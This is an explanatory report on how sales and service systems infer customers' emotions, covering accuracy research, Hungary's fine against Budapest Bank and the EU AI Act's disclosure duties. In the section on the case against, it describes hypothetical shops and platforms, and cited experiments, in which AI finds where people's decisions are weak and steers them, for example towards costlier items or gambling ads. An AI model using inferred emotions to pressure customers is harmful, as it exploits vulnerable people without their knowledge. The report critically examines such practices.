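# Disclosure, Consent and Customer Control When Commercial AI Reads or Responds to Emotions

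## How sales and service systems read customers' emotions

Emotion inference is the use of software to estimate a person's emotional state from signals such as voice, face, wording or behaviour. Companies use it in call centres, chat windows and online shops, where the estimate can change which employee a customer reaches, what appears on that employee's screen, how a chatbot words its reply and which product the customer sees next. The research field behind it, affective computing, is named after a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab, who defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". *Affective Computing and Emotional Data* (Fabiano, 2025) describes how the first programs used fixed rules and simple statistics to sort faces and voices into a few basic emotions, before neural networks took over in the 2010s. Since 2020, according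 to Fabiano, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have responded to cues of mood in ordinary conversation.

A customer on the phone cannot easily notice any of this. Data protection law, the EU's AI Act and newer laws in China and several US states each govern part of the practice. Which ones apply often depends on technical details, such as whether the software analysed the voice or only the words, and whether it kept an emotion label.

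### One call, from voice to action

In *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, written for the trade publication CX Today, Fisher (2026) gives the example of a customer who rings her bank about a payment she does not recognise. Her voice shakes and she talks fast.

On a phone call, the system first captures the sound of the customer's voice, and speech recognition software turns the speech into text. On a video call, the system can also capture the customer's face. In a chat, it has only what the customer types.

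Next, software turns the signal into features, numbers that a program can compare. For a voice, these are traditionally pitch, pace, volume and the spread of energy across high and low frequencies. Newer systems use neural networks to choose the features. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, in which some networks process the raw sound, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a language network turns the transcript into numbers, and further layers combine the streams. For a face, a network first detects edges and textures, then the larger patterns that go with particular expressions.

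A classifier then produces the label. It gives each possible emotion a raw score z and converts the scores into shares that add up to one, usually with the formula p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summing over all the emotions on the list. Our caller might come out at 0.62 frustrated, 0.25 fearful and 0.13 neutral (the figures are invented). The top share serves as the confidence score. The network learned from recordings that outside listeners had labelled, so 0.62 is an estimate of how such listeners would label a clip like this one, not of the chance that she feels frustrated. The MEDUSA team made this explicit by training on the listeners' votes, so that a clip with two votes for "happy" and one for "neutral" counted as two-thirds happy. Other systems skip named emotions and place the voice on scales of valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong).

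In the last step, the system acts on the label. In Fisher's example, the platform marks the caller as "frustrated", sends her to a retention queue, where staff try to keep customers from leaving, and prompts the employee to calm her down. A chatbot might soften its tone instead, and a sales system might make an offer. The label did this caller some harm, because she wanted the fraud desk and her first sentence would have been enough to get her there.

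### Four kinds of system

Keyword spotting is the simplest kind of system. It searches the transcript for set words and often logs silences, interruptions and the length of the call. It would catch "I don't recognise this payment" but would not estimate how the caller feels.

Sentiment analysis classifies words as positive, negative or neutral. It would probably classify her sentence as negative, which describes the message fairly but gives the bank little information about her. More detailed versions label the text with emotions such as anger or gratitude, so they do infer emotion, though only from words.

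Some systems infer a customer's emotions from her voice or face, and could mark her as distressed even if her words were polite. The AI Act's term "emotion recognition system" covers only tools that work from this sort of biometric data. Fisher points out that some vendors sell voice-based inference as "sentiment analysis", so a buyer has to find out what data the tool uses.

The fourth kind is a language model that adapts to mood. A chatbot may answer "That must be worrying, let me look at the payment now" without using an emotion classifier or recording "worried" in a customer file, because its training made such a reply likely after such a message. This is emulated empathy, a display of care that does not depend on any inference about the customer. A language model can also label emotions if instructed to. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut,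 Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking robot that ran on a language model with two instructions. One was for the conversation, and the other, given every three turns, produced the emotion label by telling the model to name the user's most notable emotion.

Some newer models take in and reply with sound, so tone of voice could shape the answer with no transcript or label in between, but so far it does so only partly. In *SPEARBench* (2026), a test of such models, their replies mostly matched the positive or negative tone of the question but bore little relation to its energy or dominance, while human replies followed all three.

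### The case for and against

The argument for emotion inference is that some customers need help but do not ask for it. Fisher lists a bereaved person closing an account, an elderly customer struggling with an energy bill and someone disputing a transaction. These customers fare badly in a rigid automated menu and would benefit from a quick transfer to a skilled person. Companies also have a reason to catch anger early, because service research suggests that bad feelings lower satisfaction and loyalty more than equally strong good feelings raise them.

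The best evidence on whether responding to emotion helps customers is mixed. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people played customers of airlines, online shops, travel sites and telecoms firms in 2,148 written chats. They believed they were talking to a machine, but a human operator wrote every reply and tried to steer the chat towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. When the operator explained something, 34.5% of the emotion labels on the customer's next turn were gratitude, compared with 11.3% after an expression of empathy. Trying to cheer the customer up led to nearly the same endings as staying neutral. Solving the problem did more than acknowledging the mood in these chats, though some of the gap in gratitude may be due to timing, since operators tend to sympathise while a problem is still open and explain once they have an answer.

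The first objection to these systems is that they make mistakes. Accent, dialect, disability, neurodivergence, culture and a bad line all change how a person sounds, and someone who speaks loudly may be standing in a noisy street. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 employees at the call centre of a Chinese power company, where software showed tags for the customer's emotion during the call. One complained that the tool went by volume alone and often mistook normal loudness for a bad attitude. Most ignored the tags, saying they could easily tell the customer's mood themselves. The study covered one site, and the researchers had no usage logs to check the accounts against. Still, it suggests that the effect of a wrong tag depends heavily on who or what acts on it, since an automatic routing rule will follow a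 tag that an employee could disregard.

Hidden profiling is another objection. In *The Price of Emotion*, an article for business lawyers, Kempe imagines a service line that analyses voices to find angry callers and answer them first. Over time, the software links certain speech patterns to cancelling the service. It then becomes a tool for predicting which customers will leave, a use not disclosed in the privacy policy.

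Another concern is pressure to buy at a weak moment. Kempe describes a hypothetical online shop that tracks a shopper's face and eye movements and moves more expensive items up the page, and a hypothetical platform that detects gambling addictions and shows those users casino advertisements. Kempe also cites three experiments in which AI learned from participants' responses where their decision-making was weak, then steered them towards a chosen action. An offer that arrives just after software has marked someone as anxious or lonely would work on the same principle, and the customer would not see what had prompted it.

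### Do outward signs reveal emotion?

All of this depends on people showing what they feel. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a long review of research on faces that became the standard reference for skeptics. They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also show anger in many other ways, which vary with culture and situation, and a scowl can also mean concentration. They concluded that a face alone is weak evidence of a feeling. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues argued in the same journal that much of the problem came from relying on six basic emotions, and that using many more categories would reveal more consistent patterns in how people express themselves.

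The argument has since spread to voice and text, where it is largely about labels. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 88 research papers on emotion in speech. Nearly 64% used at least one of six popular datasets, four of which consist of acted emotion. Many datasets were labelled by people other than the speaker, so a model trained on them learns how third parties perceive a speaker. None of the six was built for talking machines, although the most common reason for the research was to make machines more responsive. The label "frustrated", which our bank customer received, appeared in 3.4% of the papers.

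In the Dutch-language service chats, the emotions that observers perceived often differed from those that participants reported feeling. Labat and colleagues asked participants to label their own first conversation and compared the labels with those of three outside annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.61 with one another but 0.21 with the participants. Fear was among the worst cases, since more than 70% of it appeared only in the participants' own reports. The participants were acting out a scenario, which makes it less clear what they actually felt, but the robot study found a similar gap in live conversation. Its 20 users kept serious, concentrated faces even when they reported positive feelings, and the language model's analysis of their words matched their reports better than the facial software did.

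Defenders can answer that a human clerk also relies only on outward signs, and that a machine which perceives what a considerate listener perceives is good enough for customer service. That is a reasonable standard. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), ten students judged spoken items that depended on tone of voice. Their median accuracy was 63% on single turns, where guessing would give 50%, and 90% in a task with several turns. People also do poorly on isolated clips, then, but they do much better with context, and a clerk can ask the customer what is wrong.

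### How accurate the systems are

Accuracy figures for speech depend heavily on whether the speakers were acting. On RAVDESS, a set of recordings by 24 professional actors in eight emotions, the better models of 2023 reached about 92%, according to the comparison in *EmoHRNet* (2025). Natural speech is much harder. In the Interspeech 2025 challenge, 93 research teams worked with clips of spontaneous speech from podcasts, according to the organisers' summary, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. The MEDUSA system won the task of naming one of eight emotions, with 43% accuracy on recordings not used in its training, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight equally common labels.

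Software can detect broad tone more easily than a specific emotion. Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025) came first on valence in the same challenge, with an agreement score of about 0.70 out of 1. They note in *Lessons Learnt* that valence shows mainly in the words, while arousal and dominance show mainly in the voice. Software can therefore tell more reliably that a caller with a shaking voice is worked up than whether she is angry, afraid or excited. The best model in *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) reached a correlation of 0.42 with experts' ratings of many finer emotions.

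*Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) found similar results in a real workplace. Three freely available models labelled recordings of 65 patients, averaging 18 seconds, with one of six emotions. The two better models each got 40 of 65 right (61.5%), but with so few recordings the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 73%.

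The clinic test also shows why buyers need to check which accuracy measure a sales brochure uses, because the same two models scored 87.2% on average accuracy per emotion. That measure counts six yes-or-no answers for every recording, one for each emotion, which makes 390 answers in all. A misread recording gets two of its six answers wrong, one for the correct emotion and one for the emotion the model chose instead. So 25 misread recordings produce 50 wrong answers out of 390, and 87.2% of the answers are correct. A company that buys such a tool to route callers needs the lower figure, which is the share of recordings labelled correctly.

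Systems that read emotion from text appear to do better. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which the best systems reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 on short English texts. An F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that were right with the share of real cases the software found, and macro-F1 averages it over all the emotions so that rare ones count as much as common ones. But the organisers chose material likely to be rich in emotion, and they defined the target as perceived emotion, meaning what most people would think the writer felt.

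Customer service text is duller. About half of the customer messages in the chats that Labat and colleagues collected were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be right half the time. Their trained models reached 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 0.43. The spread between emotions matters more than the average:

| Emotion in the customer's message | F1 score (Dutch and English models) |
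|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.90–0.91 |
| Anger | 0.38–0.40 |
| Annoyance | 0.11–0.15 |
| Fear | 0 |

The models were good at recognising when customers said "thank you", but they scored zero on detecting fear, even though helping frightened customers is the leading argument for the practice. Fear made up under 1% of the test material, which partly explains the score, but it is also rare in real service chats. The models did even worse at predicting the mood of a customer's next message, which a company would need to do to prevent an argument. Their accuracy was 53% to 55%, barely above what they would have achieved by always answering "neutral".

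Scores fall further when AI is judged against customers' own accounts of their feelings. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 real conversations between people and language models, in which the people labeled their own mood shifts from a list of 20 feelings. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tried to predict these labels, and the best exact-match F1 was 0.14. Partial credit for near misses, such as "nervous" for "jittery", raised the best score to 0.28. Only eleven people took part, and exact agreement on 20 overlapping words is a strict test. How well a model predicted which reply a person would prefer was also largely independent of how well it named the emotion, so a chatbot may respond well to a mood it would label wrongly.

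None of these tests used recordings from commercial call centres, which mostly keep their data private, and vendors' products may perform better or worse. The Dutch data protection authority also has doubts about the technology's reliability.

### What the customer never chose to tell

Suppose a bank records a customer's call and keeps a transcript. She chose the words in it and roughly remembers them, so she can point out a mistake. The bank also infers the label "frustrated, 0.62" from the tremor in her voice, which she could not fully control, and stores it in a system she cannot see. A correct label may reveal a feeling she was trying to hide. If the label is wrong, she has no occasion to correct it, and it may still be on her record when she next calls.

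Fabiano distinguishes emotional data that people give directly, for instance in a survey, from data that companies derive from behaviour, and notes that users of commercial products may know little about the second kind and have few chances to refuse it. Kempe points out that voice and word choice may also reveal information about a person's mental health, which many privacy laws protect more strictly than ordinary personal data. The usual notice that a call may be recorded does not tell customers that such information could be inferred.

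The law's main responses to this problem go by four terms.

- Notice means telling a person what the company is doing, with or without giving a choice. Example: the bank plays a message that software will estimate callers' mood from their voices.
- Consent, or opt-in, is the person's agreement before the processing starts. Example: the bank asks the caller to press 1 to allow voice analysis, and leaves it off if she does nothing.
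- Objection, or opt-out, is the right to stop processing that the company may otherwise carry out by default. Example: the analysis runs from the first second until the caller tells the bank to end it.
- Legitimate interest is a ground in EU data protection law for processing personal data without consent, provided the person's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. Example: the bank keeps recordings of calls so that it can settle disputes about what the two sides agreed.

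A company that relies on legitimate interest to analyze callers' emotions must normally respect a caller's objection. It must also tell callers about the analysis, since they cannot object to it if they don't know about it.

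## Budapest Bank: a fine for analysing callers' emotions without telling them

On 8 February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority (NAIH) fined Budapest Bank for using software that guessed the mood of customers who phoned its service line. NAIH applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Lawyers at CMS's Budapest office analysed the full decision in Chambers' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics* (2022) and called the case the first in which an EU regulator had investigated AI voice analysis.

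### A nightly list of unhappy callers

The bank recorded every service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a case summary published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The law firm Lewis Silkin adds in *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) that the software logged silences and people talking over each other, and measured the speed, volume and tone of speech. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and senior employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The software kept the results for 45 days with the recording, which staff could replay.

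NAIH's *Annual report 2021* lists the bank's aims for the system as checking call quality, preventing complaints, keeping customers from leaving and making staff more efficient. The bank also used the results to rate the work of its nearly 180 call centre employees. There was a business case for automation, since CMS's lawyers say that a call centre without it can check only 1–2% of its calls.

The bank admitted that it had not told customers about the analysis. According to Lewis Silkin, it explained that doing so would have made the introduction to each call too long. The CMS lawyers estimate that reading out a full privacy notice would take 10 to 15 minutes. As an easy alternative, they suggest playing a short message about the analysis and pointing callers to the full notice.

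The authority came across the analysis during another procedure and opened an investigation on its own initiative in 2021, without a customer complaint. This is rare. The law firm Noerr, in *What can we learn from the annual report of the Hungarian DPA* (2022), counts 56 GDPR investigations and proceedings that the authority opened on its own initiative that year, against 2,161 that followed complaints. A regulator that depends on complaints will miss most hidden analysis, because customers cannot complain about analysis they don't know about.

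The bank maintained that the system stored no identifiable personal data, which would have put the system outside the GDPR. The authority disagreed because every call had a unique number that the bank could link to a customer. Lewis Silkin report that the authority treated the ranking as automated decision-making because it influenced which customers employees chose to call. They question this because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The authority ultimately found no breach of Article 22 and based its decision on general rules that apply even when software only informs a person's decision.

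### The failed balancing test

Under Article 6(1) of the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for any use of personal data. The bank chose legitimate interest, which applies only if the company needs the processing to pursue that interest. Companies usually record how they weighed their interest against people's rights in a written balancing test.

The authority found that the bank had established only that the analysis served its own aims. The bank had not examined whether the analysis was proportionate or how it affected callers, and it had played down the risks. Yet its own impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, had rated the analysis as high-risk, partly because it could profile or score people. Neither the impact assessment nor the balancing test contained a real remedy. The balancing test assumed that customers received proper information and could object,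 although the bank had known for years that they could not. Noerr's lawyers conclude that writing a document does not amount to complying with the law.

The bank also combined two interests that people may judge differently, keeping customers and working more efficiently. A caller may be glad of an apology the next day and still see no reason for her voice to be used in an employee's appraisal. If a company weighs both interests together, the more sympathetic one can make the other seem justified. The authority did consider cost savings separately. According to the CMS lawyers, it wrote that managing with fewer staff was "not in itself a proportionate and adequate reason" to take away people's fundamental rights.

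The authority then wrote that the only possible basis for this processing was informed consent that the customer gives freely and actively. It added that a company may not fall back on legitimate interest just because no other basis fits. DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022) presents this as a rule for all voice analysis that infers emotions, but the CMS lawyers call it only a hint and say that each case needs its own examination.

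### Purpose, notice and objection

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR (purpose limitation) requires companies to collect data for specific, stated purposes and not to reuse it in ways that conflict with them. Article 6(4) lists what to consider before a new use, including the link between the old and new purposes and the consequences for the person. Budapest Bank's privacy notice listed quality control and complaint prevention, but not customer retention, one of the main reasons for the ranking. In a similar hypothetical from Kempe, a service line's software for finding angry callers becomes a tool for predicting who will leave.

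The authority also found breaches of the transparency rules in Articles 5(1)(a), 12(1) and 13. These rules require a company to tell people, in plain language and when it collects their data, what it will do with the data and what rights they have. The bank's notice contained only general statements and nothing of substance about voice analysis. CMS's lawyers argue that a notice must also cover data the software creates, such as an emotion label, because the caller never supplied it.

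The bank would have struggled to write such a notice. The software's developer kept the details of its method as a trade secret, and the bank did not know which characteristics produced the ranking, so it could not have told a customer why she was near the top of the list. A company that buys emotion inference from a vendor still has to explain it, and needs this information before signing the contract.

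Article 21(1) lets people object for reasons to do with their own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 21(2) lets them object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company must always stop. The authority found that the bank had breached both. Lewis Silkin explains that the authority classed the analysis as marketing because the bank wanted to keep its customers by satisfying them. Many companies would not expect a call-back to an unhappy customer to count as marketing. If other authorities take the same view, a company that analyses voices to win customers back will have to stop whenever a customer objects.

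NAIH also reasoned that before a short or one-off analysis starts, customers must be told about it and be able to refuse it, because the right to object is meaningless once the analysis is over.

The remaining breaches concern how the bank built the system. Article 24(1) requires a company to take suitable technical and organisational measures to comply with the GDPR, and Article 25 requires it to build data protection into its systems from the start and, by default, to process only the data it needs. According to the EDPB summary, objecting was technically impossible, and the bank planned and ran the system knowing this. Objections should have been fairly easy to handle, since the software ran at night, hours after most calls. An employee could have marked a call during the conversation so that the software would skip it.

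### What the authority thought of the software

The authority found "no recognisable emotion in 91.96% of cases", which made the system's effectiveness "highly questionable", according to CMS's lawyers. Lewis Silkin reports that the authority concluded the technology was unsuitable for achieving the bank's aims in a way proportionate to people's rights.

The figure is the share of cases without an emotion label, so it does not show how many of the labels were wrong. Most people who ring their bank are probably fairly calm, so even a perfect system would leave most calls without a label.

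Suppose the software analysed 10,000 calls and found an emotion in 804, matching the authority's percentage, and that 500 callers were really upset (an invented number). If all 500 were among the 804, the software missed none of them, and about 38% of its labels were false alarms. If only 100 were, it missed four out of five upset callers, and about 88% of its labels were false alarms. Someone would have to listen to a sample of calls with and without labels to tell these cases apart.

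The authority's figure of 8% is the share of all calls that the tool labelled, not the share of angry or desperate callers it found. It therefore does not support the more positive reading that the CMS lawyers suggest either, in which a tool that finds 10% of those callers is already useful.

Even so, the doubt counted against the bank. A company that relies on legitimate interest has to show that the processing is necessary, which is hard to show if the software does not work. The GDPR makes the company responsible for demonstrating compliance, so the authority did not have to prove that the software failed. The accuracy research in the previous section also gives little reason to assume that it worked.

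Better software might not have satisfied the authority. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* reports that the authority would accept AI that assesses people's emotions only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the possible harm, such as some kinds of patient treatment.

### Is an inferred emotion specially protected data?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain especially sensitive data unless a listed exception applies. The protected categories include data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Emotion is not a protected category, so an emotion label gets this stronger protection only if it also belongs to one of those categories.

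Article 9's protection for biometric data does not help callers much. A voice recording can identify a person, but it counts as biometric data under Article 9 only if the company processes it for that purpose, and Budapest Bank's software used the voice to guess the caller's mood.

Health is the more plausible category. The GDPR defines health data as data about a person's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. Annoyance at a bank charge is not a medical condition, and a passing mood reveals little about anyone's health. If every mood counted, an employee's note that "the customer was angry" would be health data too. But speech can carry signs of illness, and a series of calls labelled "distressed" could point to depression. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the case for treating emotion labels as health data in August 2022, six months after the Hungarian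 decision. It held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, in a case where the name of someone's partner could disclose their sexual orientation. Under that approach, much depends on what a company could deduce from its emotion labels.

The Hungarian authority did not settle whether data about a customer's voice, and results such as emotion and mental state, are health data. According to the CMS lawyers, its decision suggests that they may be, but the EDPB does not list Article 9 among the breaches.

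If emotion labels were health data, a company could not justify them with a balancing test, because legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 9. CMS's lawyers write that none of the exceptions would suit voice analytics, and they advise companies to avoid recording health data at all. If a caller has a speech impediment, for example, the company should record only that her speech was incomprehensible. They do not discuss the first exception, explicit consent, which a bank could ask for. Their advice also covers only what the company writes down, so it does not help a caller whose speech impediment leads the software to mark her as agitated.

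### The fine, the order and the appeal

The authority fined the bank HUF 250 million, about EUR 650,000. The GDPR allows fines for breaches of this kind of up to EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Still, the fine was the largest for a data protection breach in Hungary at the time, according to DLA Piper.

Accounts of the accompanying order differ slightly. In its annual report, the authority writes that the bank should not analyse emotions in its voice analysis and must guarantee proper information and the right to object. According to the EDPB summary, the bank had to stop processing emotional states and could continue the data processing only if it complied with the GDPR. Lewis Silkin describes a conditional ban, which the bank could lift by producing a valid impact assessment and legal basis. Only under this last account could the bank clearly have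 resumed analysing emotions. The authority also told the bank to limit its analysis of employees to what was necessary and to explain the consequences to them.

A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in another Chambers guide, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. They do not name the court, date the judgment or mention whether the court considered the remark about consent. The litigation chapter of NAIH's *Annual report 2022* covers four cases, none of them the bank's, so the judgment may have come later.

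Lewis Silkin expected the fine to be "the first of many actions" by regulators over AI. The decision binds only Budapest Bank, and authorities in other EU countries can judge the same facts differently.

### Would a clear notice and a working objection have been enough?

If the bank had played a short message before each call saying that software would estimate the caller's mood, and had let callers refuse, it would have addressed some of the breaches better than others.

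| Breach | Would the message and the objection have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Transparency (Articles 5(1)(a), 12(1) and 13) | Yes, if customers could also read about the ranking and the call-backs |
| Right to object (Article 21) | Yes, if an objection kept the call out of that night's analysis |
| Purpose limitation (Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4)) | Only if the bank also told callers that it wanted to keep them as customers and rate its staff |
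| System design (Articles 24(1) and 25) | Mostly, though the bank would still have to justify analysing every call by default |
| Legal basis (Article 6(1)) | Not on their own, because the bank would still have to show that the analysis worked and was proportionate |

There is a case that companies may analyse callers' emotions without consent if they tell callers in advance and let them object. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* notes that the authority did not declare AI analysis of service calls unlawful as such. The authority also explained that a company relying on legitimate interest must give callers advance notice and a chance to object, which it would have had little reason to do if consent were always necessary. Dániel Necz, a lawyer who co-wrote one of DLA Piper's commentaries, similarly summarises the decision in a journal article, *A mesterséges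 intelligencia felhasználásával történő adatkezelések egyes sajátos szempontjai* (2022), as barring companies from using voice analysis to monitor callers' emotions in a way that callers cannot see, which leaves room for visible monitoring.

But the authority also had objections that no message to callers could resolve. It doubted that the software worked, it thought the benefits of assessing emotions would rarely outweigh the harm, and, according to its own account, the order bars the bank from analysing emotions at all. A bank in Hungary would therefore take a large risk by relying on telling callers about emotion analysis and letting them object. Those safeguards would probably be enough for analysing keywords and silences, which the same system also did and the order did not single out.

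Asking callers for consent would be safer, but CMS's lawyers warn that the extra step could annoy customers and drive some away. The bank would also have to serve callers who refuse, since the authority wrote that excluding people from telephone service cannot be a real option. If callers could reach the bank only by agreeing to the analysis, their consent would not be freely given.

A bank can also find unhappy customers more simply, by asking callers at the end whether they are satisfied and would like someone to ring back. The CMS lawyers leave out this option when they write that the only practical alternative to AI analysis is checking calls at random. Many callers would not answer, and some of the angriest would already have hung up. Those who did answer would know what the bank had recorded about their mood, because they would have told it themselves.

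## The EU's duty to tell customers about emotion recognition

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the EU's AI Act has required any business that uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. A company that secretly analysed its callers' moods today, as Budapest Bank did, would break this law as well as the GDPR. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose more risk. Article 50 covers systems that can mislead people who do not know what they are dealing with.

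The article is brief, and most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which the Commission approved on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from them.

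### Who must inform whom, and when

The duty falls on the deployer, the business that uses the system, not on the provider that developed it. A bank that buys voice software from a vendor has to inform its own callers. The European Commission considers the deployer to be whoever decides whether and how to use the system, even if they have no technical control over it. A telecoms company that instructs an outsourced call centre to score callers' moods is therefore still the deployer. If the call centre chose the tool and the company had no say, the duty probably falls on the call centre, because the Commission treats an advertising agency as the deployer when its client leaves such decisions to it.

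Everyone exposed to the system, including children, must receive the notice no later than their first exposure. The duty applies whether the software works during the call or afterwards, so a nightly analysis like Budapest Bank's needs a notice too. The Commission does not say whether exposure to an overnight system begins with the call or with the analysis. Giving the notice at the start of the call is safer, since the company may have no contact with the caller between the call and the analysis.

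The company can give the notice in writing, in speech or as an icon, as long as it is "clear and distinguishable". The European Commission takes this to mean that people must be able to notice and understand it easily and tell it apart from the information around it. A line in the terms of use or under layers of menus is not enough. The Commission's example for emotion recognition is a pop-up that appears before a computer game starts and tells players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. On the phone, a sentence such as "Software estimates callers' emotions from their voices" would take about three seconds, so Budapest Bank's excuse about long introductions does not justify leaving it out.

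The duty under Article 50(3) is small because the company does not have to give its reasons for using emotion recognition or mention the software's other functions. A three-second notice would be enough even if the company used the results to identify callers who might cancel and to rate its staff. Callers learn those purposes only because the GDPR requires the company to state them. The Commission allows the company to combine the two notices.

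The European Commission states that other law can still forbid the analysis even when customers are told about it, so a bank could play the message on every call and still lack a legal basis under the GDPR. Article 50(3) also gives callers no right to refuse the analysis, object to it or reach a person instead, an issue that Dutch regulators have taken up.

The only exception is for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. The Commission ties this exception to the legal powers of law enforcement authorities. A bank's fraud department does not have those powers, even if it uses software that listens for nervousness as a sign of fraud.

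### The duty to reveal that a chatbot is AI

Article 50(1) imposes a separate duty that applies whether or not a system infers emotion. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A company that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name counts as the provider.

The duty in Article 50(1) does not cover AI that only assists a human employee, such as software that suggests replies or shows a mood tag on the employee's screen, because the customer is still talking to a person. It still applies when the customer is talking to an AI, even if an employee could step in. Where AI and people both write the replies in a chat, the customer must be told which ones the AI generated, unless an employee properly reviewed and sent them.

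Providers also need not disclose the use of AI where it is obvious, but the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. It applies the exception to coding assistants that only professional developers use, but not to helpdesk chatbots, because customers may think a person is answering. The exception does not apply merely because people know that chatbots exist, since they may still fail to recognise one.

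"This is an AI-powered assistant" is acceptable at the start of a call, but "assistant" alone is ambiguous, a tone alone is insufficient, and "Services on this website use AI" is too general. An AI agent that makes sales calls must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is calling.

One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as complaints handling, financial advice and conversations in which users may express distress. Companies buy emotion inference largely for conversations like these, so a company that can detect a customer's distress will find it hard to explain why it did not repeat the notice.

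A breach of either duty carries a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of EUR 2 billion could be fined up to EUR 60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of EUR 10 million up to EUR 300,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. But hidden analysis rarely leads to complaints, so enforcement will depend largely on whether the authorities investigate on their own initiative, as the Hungarian one did.

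### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 50(3) applies only to an "emotion recognition system", which Article 3(39) defines as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Each part of this definition excludes some systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain most of the parts, because the Act uses the same definition to decide which systems are high-risk.

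The requirement of an AI system leaves out simple rule-based programs, such as one that searches a transcript for the word "cancel".

A system's purpose is the use its provider intends, so a classifier sold to call centres to score callers' moods clearly counts as emotion recognition. Newer sound-to-sound models are harder to classify because they can react to a caller's tone without an emotion label. If the vendor advertises that its voice agent senses frustration, the purpose is clear. But if the agent tends to answer upset callers more gently because of its training, the vendor can argue that it was never meant to infer emotion. Callers would then not be told, even though their tone of voice had affected the answers. The Commission leaves the question open in its remarks on AI companions, which it says might in certain cases be intended for emotion recognition on voice or video calls.

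The terms "emotions" and "intentions" have a wide meaning. The European Commission includes satisfaction, and it warns companies not to get round the rule by calling an emotion an "attitude". "Intentions" seems to cover a tool that predicts from a caller's voice that she is about to leave, which matters for sales. Physical states such as pain and tiredness do not count.

Detecting an obvious expression does not by itself count as emotion recognition, so it does not trigger the duty to notify customers. Software that only records "caller raised her voice" falls outside the definition, but it would need a notice if it recorded "caller is angry" because she raised her voice.

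The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require that the data can identify the person, so a tool that measures an anonymous caller's pitch still uses biometric data.

### The call-centre example and high-risk status

Point 1(c) of Annex III to the Act classes emotion recognition as a high-risk use of AI. One of the European Commission's practical examples is a call-centre system that evaluates the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices. Such a system is covered whether the company uses it to compile satisfaction statistics, to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human or to improve customer care, and whether or not it is meant to identify the customer. Most voice-based products sold to service departments fit this description.

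The example is still a draft. The European Commission published it for consultation on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended the deadline for comments to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have adopted one. The draft status also affects Article 50(3), because the July guidelines on transparency are final but rely on the high-risk guidelines for the meaning of "emotion recognition system". Companies have had to follow the duty since August, although the examples may still change. The call-centre example follows so closely from the Act's wording that the Commission seems unlikely to reverse it.

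The draft also mentions a possible exemption from high-risk status. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider makes this assessment itself, but must document it and register the system. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate something personal about them. Scoring a caller's mood looks like profiling, and even a tool that reports only averages has to score each caller first. In July the European Commission wrote that every emotion recognition system is high-risk unless the Act bans it, and did not mention the exemption.

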